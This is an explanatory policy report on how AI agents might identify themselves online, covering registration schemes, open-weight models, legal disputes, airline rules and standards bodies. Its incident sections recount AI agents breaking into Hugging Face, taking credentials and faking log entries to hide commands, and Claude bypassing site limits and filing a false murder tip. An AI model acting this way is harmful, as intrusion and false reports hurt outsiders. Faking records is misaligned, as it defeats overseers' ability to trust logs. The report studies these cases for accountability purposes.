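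Renewals are a nuisance for small developers, however. A large company can assign staff to them, but a student with a travel assistant might miss a deadline and have the agent blocked by every airline. A flat fee for each deployer would be fairer than a fee for each agent, because experimenting often means starting and discarding many agents. The stricter requirements could also apply only to payments and other risky actions, as Hadfield and colleagues suggest. A student could then build an agent that only compares fares without meeting them.

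Agents also cross borders more easily than cars do. Aircraft cross borders under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which gives each one the nationality of the country that registers it and forbids valid registration in two countries at once. No such treaty exists for agents. An Estonian code would be of little use to an airline in Brazil, and a mandatory Chinese code could force a foreign deployer to register the same agent twice. Legal Entity Identifiers could partly solve this because they already identify organisations across borders, but they don't cover ordinary people who run their own agents.

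Even if the airline finds a foreign deployer, the two may disagree about which country's courts should hear the dispute. To address this, the American Arbitration Association and a group of companies have published the Legal Context Protocol, which lets an agent look up a transaction's terms, governing law and dispute procedure before it buys anything. The protocol would have given Ana's airline a place to bring its claim if the company behind her assistant had agreed to the terms.

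## What can be done about agents that carry no identity?

The Legal Context Protocol helps only if the company behind Ana's assistant agrees to its terms. The other schemes so far (signatures, delegation tokens, attestation and registers) also need somebody on the agent's side to cooperate. Suppose another traveller, Ben, downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and runs an agent on his own computer. Ben is then both deployer and principal, and no company signs his agent's requests, keeps a log or can shut the agent down. If he leaves out the signature, the airline gets an unsigned request, like most of its traffic.

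Ben can also let the agent use his ordinary browser, where he is already logged in. The airline then sees his account, his home connection and his usual device. It can bill him, which may be all it needs, but it can't easily tell that an agent made the booking.

### How good are the models anyone can run?

Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days after closed models they reached the same scores. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In May the research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January.

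The gap seems to be wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October. The UK's AI Security Institute had found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the overall gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers are finding it harder to rent advanced chips and to train on the outputs of American models.

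Even if open-weight models trail closed ones by nine months, Ben could download a model about as good as today's best closed one by next September, and comparing fares doesn't require the best model. Users can also remove an open-weight model's guardrails, so sites can't rely on behavior its developer trained into it, such as the refusal to use cryptocurrency that Hadfield and colleagues suggest.

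### Tracing the attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't say whose they were. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed several days to work it out:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
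| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect the incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The company analysed the log with an open-weight model on its own machines because commercial models refused to process the attack commands. The company could reconstruct what the agents did and which credentials they took, but it couldn't identify the model behind them or tell whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

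OpenAI, rather than Hugging Face, made the link between the agents and the attack, partly by luck. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, nothing connected the alert of 19 July to Hugging Face at first. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

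It took nine days from the start of the break-in to link it to OpenAI, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* could report the link a day later. That is fairly quick, but it depended on a company that kept records, investigated its own agents and contacted the victim.

### What investigators could say about individual agents

OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine its records for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

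The researchers could often also attribute a particular step to a particular instance. For example, an agent that called itself 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials, and one called JAN183411 was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. To check how complete the transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

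The names identified the agents only weakly, since the agents had made them up. METR's team at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was part of an agent's name, and a second agent had taken nearly the same name.

Most transcripts were also missing some activity, and the researchers had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked entries so that the record showed one command while they ran another. The fakes that the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out more convincing ones. They also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. A company that plans to settle disputes from its agents' logs could face the same problems.

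If Ben's agent had attacked Hugging Face, the only transcripts would have been on Ben's computer. Hadfield and colleagues also worry about agents with no human principal that run themselves on poorly monitored machines. Nobody would be reading the alerts where such an agent runs.

### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* lists several cases, including real forms that Claude submitted to government sites. On 18 July, Claude submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Claude claimed to remember seeing somebody near the scene and asked the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields blank.

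The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* notes that officials didn't explain why, so the filter may not have detected that it came from an AI system. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police looked for the tip only after Anthropic told them, and found it in the website's records.

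Anthropic had the evidence in its transcript from the first day here, but the discovery was delayed because nobody looked. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three more serious incidents that Anthropic had already found by reviewing its own transcripts. Developers could shorten such delays by routinely searching transcripts for actions that affect outsiders, such as submitted forms. But the police had no way to trace the tip to Claude themselves, and they would probably never have known if Anthropic had kept quiet.

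### Detecting software by how it behaves

When an agent carries no identity, a site can still examine how the mouse moves, how quickly text appears and in what order the visitor opens pages. It can also fingerprint the device by combining details such as screen size, fonts and browser version. According to Biometric Update, Cloudflare warns that older signals of this kind generally don't work on agent traffic, because many users of one hosted agent look identical. Ben's agent causes the reverse problem because it looks like Ben to the site.

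Behavioural checks do catch some agents. When Song and colleagues checked clicks and drags as well as answers in their CAPTCHA tests, Claude Opus 4.6 still passed about a quarter of the time. The error in the other direction, when a site mistakes a person for an agent, can matter more. Suppose a site gets a million visits, of which 50,000 come from unidentified agents, and its detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people (invented rates). It flags:

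50,000 × 0.9 = 45,000 visits by agents

950,000 × 0.01 = 9,500 visits by people

About one flagged visit in six is then a person's.

Some people are more likely than others to be flagged by mistake. Somebody who uses a keyboard and a screen reader (software that reads pages aloud) may never move a mouse, and somebody who dictates may fill a text box all at once. People who block scripts or use a VPN give the detector less data, and the Tor Browser is designed to make its users look alike. If disabled people who use assistive tools made 1% of the human visits in the example, and the detector flagged 20% of those visits, they would account for 1,900 of the 9,500 false alarms, or a fifth. An airline that blocked every flagged visitor would shut some of these people out every time they tried to book.

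A stricter detector catches more agents but also flags more people by mistake. A site can reasonably use a weak signal to slow a visitor down or ask for a login, but it needs much better evidence to refuse to sell someone a ticket.

### Recognising the model

The tests for a swapped model let the tester choose the questions, but a website usually gets only the text the agent decided to send. The false police tip was three ordinary sentences that a human witness might have written, so a fingerprint based on them would probably be little better than a guess. A longer series of actions provides more evidence, and traps like those in *Say Shibboleth* can reveal the model even when the agent lies about it. But Hugging Face couldn't name the model it was dealing with from the 17,000 events it had.

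A correct answer is most useful when the model is hosted, because the victim can then ask the developer to search its logs for the request and find the customer. If the model is open-weight, everyone who has downloaded it remains a suspect. Watermarks in the text have a similar limit. Chan and colleagues point out that they are meant to show that an AI system produced something, not which one, though they could be made to carry an ID. Ben can also run his model with software that doesn't add a watermark.

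### Records held by other companies

Even an agent with no credentials uses services from companies that may have records of who is behind it. A cloud company knows which account rented a machine, an internet provider can often match an IP address and time to a subscriber, and a card company knows whose card was used. If Ben's agent books a ticket, the airline can probably find him through the payment alone. If an agent pays nothing, the airline may have to persuade the police or a court to request the records before the provider deletes them.

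These records identify an account holder, who may have had nothing to do with the agent. The storage account in the Hugging Face case belonged to a customer whose login details were already public, and the agents also worked from a computer that another customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. Provider records alone would probably have led investigators to these two bystanders first. The shared account was still useful, because both companies found it in their own evidence and could match it.

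Agents that run on their owner's hardware leave no cloud records, and a VPN or a provider in an uncooperative country can stop investigators from tracing the network address to the owner. Records are therefore more useful for identifying careless deployers than careful criminals.

### When default distrust works

A site can limit what unidentified agents may do without finding out who sent them. Chan and colleagues suggest that financial services slow down agents without IDs but still admit them. They also suggest letting agents that show an ID skip CAPTCHAs, which gives honest deployers a reason to use IDs.

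An honest agent will identify itself only if that is worth more than hiding. Let I be the value of the access a site gives to identified agents, and c the cost of identification, including lost privacy. An agent that hides gets access worth H if the site takes it for a person, and U if the site detects it, which happens with probability p. Identification pays when:

I − c > (1 − p)H + pU

Suppose that a month's access to the airline is worth €1,000 to a travel assistant that passes for a person and €400 to one that the airline detects and slows down, and that identification costs €200. How good the airline's detector has to be then depends on how it treats agents that are honest about what they are:

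| Treatment of identified agents | Value of their access | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as people | €1,000 | Over 33% |
| Some restrictions | €700 | Over 83% |
| Blocked | €0 | No rate is high enough |

A site that blocks identified agents therefore gives them a reason to hide. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity has named Amazon and JPMorgan Chase among the companies that lock agents out, according to Biometric Update. The airline could also refuse unidentified agents completely, which would make U zero. In the middle row, a detection rate just over 50% would then be enough, but the airline would also refuse every person the detector wrongly flagged.

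Dishonest agents won't identify themselves truthfully whatever the incentive, so refusing them deters them only if it leaves them worse off. If a site catches 90% of attempts, an agent gets through about once in ten tries. If each try needs a new account that costs €5, a success costs about €50, which deters anyone who expects to gain less. If tries are free, as they often are when an agent only reads public pages, refusals deter almost no one. Default distrust is therefore better suited to payments and new accounts than to fare lookups. It also fails where a site needs anonymous visitors. The Philadelphia police could have stopped the false tip by requiring a name, but they would have lost real witnesses who were afraid to give one.

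### Agents that ignore the rules

Cloudflare's Bryan Becker argues that if well-behaved agents don't get more access, users will switch to one that "just doesn't follow the rules". Cloudflare has an interest in this argument because it wants sites to adopt its own tools for admitting agents, but the table is consistent with it. If Ana's assistant has to stop at every airline that blocks agents and Ben's doesn't, Ana has a reason to use one like Ben's. Hadfield and colleagues have a similar worry about payments, where strict limits could push agents towards less regulated systems.

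It is unclear how many people would do so. Biometric Update cites a Seon poll of 2,026 American adults in which half were uncomfortable letting an agent use their card details. In the same poll, 65% would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud, but Ben has no such company to turn to. He also risks his airline account if the airline catches his agent. That risk might deter people with years of saved miles, but someone who opens a new account for each trip has much less to lose.

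## Should agents be required to identify themselves?

Few laws require an agent to say what it is, so Ben's agent can leave its requests unsigned. "Identify" can mean three things. If Ana's assistant phoned a hotel, it might have to say that it is an AI, name the company that runs it, or say that it is calling for Ana.

| Duty | What the hotel gains | Laws that come closest |
|---|---|---|
| Say that one is an AI | The receptionist knows she isn't talking to a person | Article 50 of the EU's AI Act; narrower laws in California, Utah and Maine; China's labelling rules |
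| Say which agent and deployer one is | The hotel can complain, or have the agent stopped | US rules on artificial-voice calls, which must name whoever is responsible; China's hidden labels |
| Say who the user is | The hotel can bill or sue Ana | China's real-name rules, though the name goes to the online service |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that supply AI systems to design them so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. The rule would cover an agent's phone call to a hotel in Lisbon, but not its visit to the hotel's booking page, where no person is on the other end.

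California's 2018 law forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial nature in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to answer truthfully when a customer clearly asks whether they are talking to an AI. Maine requires a disclosure when a reasonable consumer might take a chatbot for a person. The Utah and Maine laws protect consumers from businesses, so they wouldn't help a hotel that gets a call from a customer's AI agent.

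China comes closest to imposing all three duties. Since September 2025 it has required visible or audible labels on AI-generated content, plus hidden labels that identify the service that produced it. Services that let people post or send messages must also check their users' real identities.

None of these laws requires an agent to identify itself to an ordinary shopping site. In the United States, companies are trying to impose that requirement themselves.

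### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, and it sued in November 2025. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the core of the dispute is Perplexity's decision not to send a User-Agent string announcing the assistant. Amazon could have used the string to block it.

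Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. A trial judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and issued a temporary ban. The appeals court suspended the ban, then overturned it on 4 August, reasoning as follows:

1. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The assistant is only a tool.
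2. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.
3. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary users, for helping Perplexity get in.

The ruling is narrow and doesn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, or whether a company with more control over its agent would count as accessing the site. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the result may differ for an agent that contacts sites directly from its company's servers. Many hosted agents work that way. The court also left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service, so the ruling created neither a duty to announce an agent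 nor a general right to send one unannounced.

The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a judge dismissed some of the amended claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

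Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse assistant since 20 September, partly because Muse didn't identify itself. Meta had told users that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Amazon argues that apps that buy things for customers should "operate openly", as food delivery apps do with restaurants. But Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) counted 99 agents, including a Google shopping agent, that Amazon's robots.txt disallows by name from the entire site, so an agent that operates openly there can expect to be turned away.

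### United bans agents, Delta admits some

Since 11 November 2026, United Airlines' terms have required written permission for any agent that searches, books or buys on its site or app, even if a person approves each step (Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*). The terms exempt search engines, assistive technology and ordinary browsers, but not agent features built into a browser. United says it will cancel agents' bookings without notice, except those made before the ban (Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*). It hasn't yet given any outside agent permission, so even those with valid credentials may not use the site or app.

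United's stated reasons for the ban are stolen logins, unintended purchases and federal rules, such as the requirement that passengers confirm at check-in that their bags contain nothing prohibited. Ana's €400 flight change shows that unintended purchases are a fair worry. But none of these reasons explains why United won't let agents look at public fares. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said he doesn't want "another middleman". The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt says in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* that fare searches cost airlines money.

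Delta supports some interactions with assistants that authenticate themselves properly, and holds passengers responsible for what their assistants book, according to news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung*. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, says the airline can recognise agents and will answer those that look for fares, but will otherwise allow only what it knows the customer wants. Shaikh's *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents* quotes him as saying of his interviewer, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is." He gave checking in as an example of what Lisa might want, though United cites it as something an agent may not lawfully do.

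AI agents account for little business so far. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that agents ordered 504 of the 320 million trips and deliveries Uber handled in the week of Halloween, or about one in 635,000. However, such counts can miss agents that pass as people.

### The case for compulsion

People often deal with an agent without having agreed to, and they may be harmed if it goes wrong. A voluntary scheme attracts mostly the deployers who expect to behave well. A legal duty to identify agents would also reach careless companies, which have money to pay damages and a reputation to lose. A company that knows victims can find it has more reason to test its agents before releasing them.

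Redress is a weaker argument for requiring identification when the agent uses a customer's account. Ana's airline can already reach her and could hold her responsible under a policy like Delta's. Identification matters more when an agent contacts a stranger and pays nothing. If Anthropic's systems had automatically attached its name to every request, the Philadelphia police could have called the company on the day Claude sent its false murder tip, as long as someone looked at the attached name.

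Identification also helps with runaway agents, because a victim who knows the deployer can ask it to stop the agent straight away. But Hugging Face's attackers worked partly from other people's accounts and machines, so a label added by OpenAI's systems wouldn't have covered everything they did.

Requiring an agent to say it is an AI has a separate justification. A receptionist who knows she is talking to software can ask for written confirmation or hang up, and won't waste sympathy on an invented story. The deployer only has to add one sentence, which reveals nothing about Ana except that she uses an assistant.

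### The case against

Anyone can read a public web page today without giving a name. If people had to identify themselves whenever an assistant read a page for them, they would lose that anonymity by using an assistant, and lose more of it as they used the assistant for more things. The assistant's company may already know too much about them. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* describes a suit alleging that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page a user visits, even when the user hasn't opened the assistant and has turned off the history setting. A duty to name users would give other companies a similar record.

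Anonymous speech has some legal protection. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A person who has an agent post a political message is still speaking, so a law requiring the agent to name its user would probably face a similar challenge.

Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity in the Amazon case. Their briefs oppose using hacking law against automated tools. They don't oppose identification duties as such, but several of their arguments also apply to such duties. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that automated tools are often the only way to investigate platforms at the scale at which they operate. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined, gives examples. ProPublica's journalists used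 software that posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. Researchers sent automated inquiries to Airbnb hosts and found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16% less likely to be accepted than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names.

Both studies depended on the platform or host not knowing that it was being tested. If the software had identified itself, Amazon could have shown it different prices, and the hosts might have answered every inquiry politely. Even the mildest requirement, that an agent say it is an AI, would have ruined the Airbnb study.

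Small developers have a different complaint. EFF says that threats of liability would leave browsing tools to "the well-resourced, the reckless, and the ignorant". It cites Facebook's 2020 threat to use anti-hacking laws against the makers of a small alternative browser. An identification duty is much milder than criminal liability, but it would expose someone like Ben, who is his own deployer.

Perplexity and its supporters also argue that an agent is merely the user's browser. After the August ruling, Jake Karr of the Knight Institute called it "a win for user control" (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). The comparison is convincing when Comet fetches a page its user asked for, but less so when an agent chooses a flight, because a browser doesn't make that choice. The appeals court noted that Comet's assistant seems to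 do more than passively collect data. Ordinary browsers also send a User-Agent string, so the comparison hardly shows that naming the software is an intrusion. If the agent is just Ana's browser, she is responsible for the €400, and she might prefer a rule that let her hold the company responsible.

### South Korea's real-name rule

The best-known test of compulsory identification involved people, not agents. From July 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities, typically with their national registration numbers, before letting them post. Users could still post under a pseudonym, but the site's operator knew who they were. In 2009 the government extended the rule to sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day.

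The rule's effect on abuse was small. The communications regulator found that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of posts in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, and a before-and-after comparison can't show that the rule caused even that drop. But in a 2012 study, the economist Alessandro Acquisti and two colleagues found a significant overall drop in abusive language, so the rule may have had some benefit. The rule was also easy to avoid. YouTube disabled uploads and comments on its Korean site rather than verify anyone, but users could still post by changing their country setting.

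The privacy risk of South Korea's real-name rule became clear in July 2011, when hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from the company behind the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The country had about 50 million people at the time. In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule as a violation of free speech. It found no clear fall in illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites and that the stored data could leak.

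This is strong evidence against requiring every agent's user to register before reading or posting, but much weaker evidence against requiring a company to identify itself, which needs no database of citizens. However, people could avoid that requirement too, by running an open-weight model at home.

### Where the sides part

Much of the argument is about what sites do with the information. EFF mainly fears that a site could veto any tool it dislikes. Its brief cites an estimate that airlines' success in undermining fare comparison services costs travellers $7.3 billion a year. Perplexity says Amazon wants to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon replies that a business should be free to choose which intermediaries it works with. The effect of a duty to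 identify agents depends greatly on whether sites may then block them.

Agents could be required to identify themselves and websites to let them in, as European rules already require of budgeting apps and banks. The apps used to log in with customers' own passwords, much as shopping agents do now. Under rules that took full effect in September 2019, the apps have to identify themselves to the bank with a certificate, and the bank has to let them in if the customer has agreed. A similar rule for agents would answer Amazon's complaint about secrecy and much of EFF's complaint about vetoes. But the banking apps also need approval from a regulator, so a similar rule wouldn't help hobbyists.

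### Duties that rise with the stakes

Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for consequential actions. Applied to all three duties, the idea might look like this:

| What the agent does | Say it is an AI? | Name the deployer? | Name the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads public pages | No | No | No |
| Phones or writes to a person | Yes | If the person asks or complains | No |
| Buys something or changes an account | Yes | Yes | Only as far as a human customer must |
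| Opens a bank account or orders dangerous materials | Yes | Yes, with proof | Yes, with proof |

Identification duties would have to depend on what an agent is doing rather than apply to the agent at all times. Ana's booking agent could then compare fares on forty sites anonymously and identify itself only to the airline that sells the ticket.

Volume is a problem for any such scale. One polite email is harmless, but a million can overwhelm a small office, and forty fare searches for each traveller cost airlines money. Limits on requests address this better than requiring agents to identify themselves, and they can work with anonymous credentials.

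Research needs an exception, because the Airbnb study would break the rule in the second row. The Knight Institute has proposed that Congress create a safe harbour (protection from liability) for privacy-preserving research in the public interest. Lawmakers could extend this protection to researchers who record their plans with a university or regulator before sending undeclared agents, though an independent journalist might still struggle to qualify.

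Disabled users may also need an exception. United exempts assistive technology, but a blind traveller might use the same booking agent as Ana because the airline's page doesn't work with a screen reader. If the airline admitted undeclared agents only for disabled people, those customers would have to reveal a disability to use one. It would be simpler to let any customer's agent buy a ticket on the same terms, once it has identified itself and its operator.

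## Who sets the standards and who controls access?

If airlines had to serve every agent that identified itself, they and the agents' deployers would have to agree on a format for the identification and on whose claims to accept. Standards bodies are developing the formats, mostly in public. Companies that filter web traffic make many of the decisions about whom to accept, and they answer mainly to their own customers.

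### The standards bodies

| Body | Problem | Main documents | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (US) | How organisations should manage agents' identities | February concept paper, October design tenets | Demonstrations and a practice guide planned |
| IETF, Web Bot Auth group | Recognising automated web traffic | *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* | Adopted draft, still at its first group version |
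| IETF, workload identity group | Identifying programs across different systems | AIMS, a proposal for agents | Individual submission |
| IETF, OAuth group | Giving software limited access | OAuth 2.0, Token Exchange | Published standards; McGuinness's addition for agents is an individual draft |
| OpenID Foundation | Login and user approval | OpenID Connect, a white paper on agents | Login standard published; agent group still collecting use cases |
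| W3C | Portable identifiers and credentials | Decentralized identifiers, verifiable credentials | Published standards |
| FIDO Alliance | Login without passwords | Passkey specifications | In wide use, designed for people |
| ISO and IEC | Driving licences on phones | ISO/IEC 18013-5 | Published in 2021, designed for people |
| China's industry ministry | Registering agents | Seven standards | Guidance, with compulsory codes planned after pilots |

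A draft's status is easy to misread. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and it has no formal standing, according to the notice on Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, an earlier version of the Web Bot Auth text. The file name usually shows whether a working group has adopted a draft. This earlier version was called draft-meunier-web-bot-auth-architecture, after one of its authors, while the version that the working group adopted in September is called draft-ietf-webbotauth-httpsig-protocol.

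A group's chairs normally ask its members whether they want to work on a draft before the group adopts it. In February, for example, Pauly (2026) gave the IETF's HTTP group two weeks to respond to a draft about distributing the keys for signed requests. Adoption means that the group will develop the text, but the group still has to agree on a final version and the IETF's steering group has to review it. According to the guide *web-bot-auth*, the Web Bot Auth group was due to submit its standards by 30 April 2026 and its operational advice by 31 August. It adopted the main text on 1 September.

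NIST has moved faster, but it is writing guidance rather than protocols. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists three priorities: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST received more than 600 responses to its concept paper on agent identity, and in October it used them to write ten principles, published in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions.

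Unlike the February paper, the October principles cover consumer uses as well as enterprise ones, and NIST plans demonstrations of both, followed by a practice guide with worked examples. It acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST was due to present the feedback and the plans at a conference on 10 November, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project was still inviting comments that month. (Its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI.)

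The OpenID Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group* lists protocol development as out of scope, so the group can identify a gap but has to pass it to a working group. One gap it has identified is what a token should contain when it moves between two agents. In its reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned that agents need detailed responses from identity systems that are still maturing.

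### What is ready and what is missing

Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, guidelines and regulations in April 2026 and rated only one, workload identity, as ready for production. They rated five as partial solutions. SAML, an older standard for company logins, failed because it assumes that a person is using a browser. Grouped by function, Otsuka and colleagues found:

| Function | State | What is missing |
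|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The most mature | Evidence about the agent's instructions and what it will do next |
| Permission passed on once | Partly covered by OAuth | A way to match permissions to an agent's abilities |
| Permission passed through several agents | No production-ready standard | A common format for the whole chain, and a shared vocabulary for permissions |
| Governance | Mostly lists of problems | Instructions that an organisation could follow |

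The payments company Block runs workload identity and OAuth together in production, which gives some practical support to the favourable verdict on authentication. AIMS, a proposal that combines the same standards for agents, has a lower rating because it is unfinished. In the version that Otsuka and colleagues examined, the security section contained only "TODO Security".

The missing vocabulary is a serious problem for delegation. Suppose Ana's login provider grants her assistant a permission called "travel.manage", and the assistant passes on one called "booking.change". The airline can check both signatures, but its software can't determine whether "booking.change" is part of "travel.manage" unless somebody has defined both names. A better signature scheme wouldn't help, because airlines, login providers and agent companies would have to agree on a list of permissions, which takes negotiation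 more than engineering.

### Four sources of control

A company can control access without writing any of the standards. If it issues credentials, it can refuse one to the company behind an AI assistant. If it keeps the list of trusted issuers, it can make a valid credential useless by leaving the issuer off the list. If it verifies traffic for many sites, it decides what counts as a failed check on all of them. If it sets the default rules, they apply to every site whose owner doesn't change them.

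Web Bot Auth largely removes the issuer's power, because deployers publish their own keys on their own domains. It doesn't affect the other three. An airline that receives a valid signature from an unfamiliar domain still needs a reason to let the agent in, and many sites will rely on the company that filters their traffic to provide one.

### Cloudflare's several roles

Cloudflare is the clearest example because it is involved in so many stages. One of its engineers wrote the Web Bot Auth draft with a colleague from Google, and the company helped start PACT and Trusted Agent Delegation. More than 20% of web domains sit behind its network, where it verifies bots and supplies the default rules for admitting them. It also sells services to agent developers, and its platform runs automated programs for thousands of operators. In July 2026 it began a pilot that gives OpenAI access to signals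 from its network, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026).

Cloudflare's directory, BotBase, lists hundreds of bots and agents and classifies each by what it does, such as searching, training models or acting for a user. Besides ending default access for Verified bots, Cloudflare now refuses that status to any bot that reproduces pages in full. It announced in Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September a crawler with several purposes would have to satisfy a site's rules for all of them. A site that blocks training would therefore also block Googlebot, which Google uses for both search and training. In August, Cloudflare set four disclosure requirements that a multi-purpose crawler must meet to avoid the block.

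This use of Cloudflare's power could help small publishers. They can't make Google separate its crawlers, because blocking Googlebot would remove them from Google's search results. Cloudflare, which filters a fifth of the web, has a better chance. But this also lets one private company set terms for both Google and a student with a travel assistant, and the student is far less able to object.

When Cloudflare hosts one company's agent and checks a rival's, it also has a commercial reason to favor its own customer. Critics haven't shown that it does, and it would risk losing websites as customers if it let in agents that abused them. Agent Community, a website about AI agents, argues that the arrangement "looks and feels like a moat" because the best experience is inside Cloudflare's own system. The site also complained that Cloudflare required a minimum amount of traffic, but the current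 rules, in Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, don't include a minimum.

Cloudflare calls the loss of trusted status across its network "a deterrent with teeth". A company that Cloudflare has misjudged faces the same penalty. If Cloudflare's share of airline sites matched its share of the web, a wrong decision could shut Ana's assistant out of about eight of the forty sites it checks.

### Two attempts to certify devices

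Disputes about who may vouch for web traffic predate AI agents. In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity for the Chrome browser. A website would ask the browser for a token containing a statement about the device and its software, signed by an attester such as a Google service on an Android phone. The site could then decide whether to trust the visitor. This resembled remote attestation, but the website would be checking its visitor's machine.

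Mozilla opposed the proposal, arguing that anyone who follows common standards should be able to take part in the web. It warned that checks for human visitors would obstruct assistive technology, search engines and archives. A new browser would also have needed an attester to recognise it before sites would let its users in. Google's engineers had considered a partial remedy, in which browsers would withhold the token on a small share of visits to discourage sites from refusing everyone without one. Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 and announced a narrower version for web pages shown inside Android apps.

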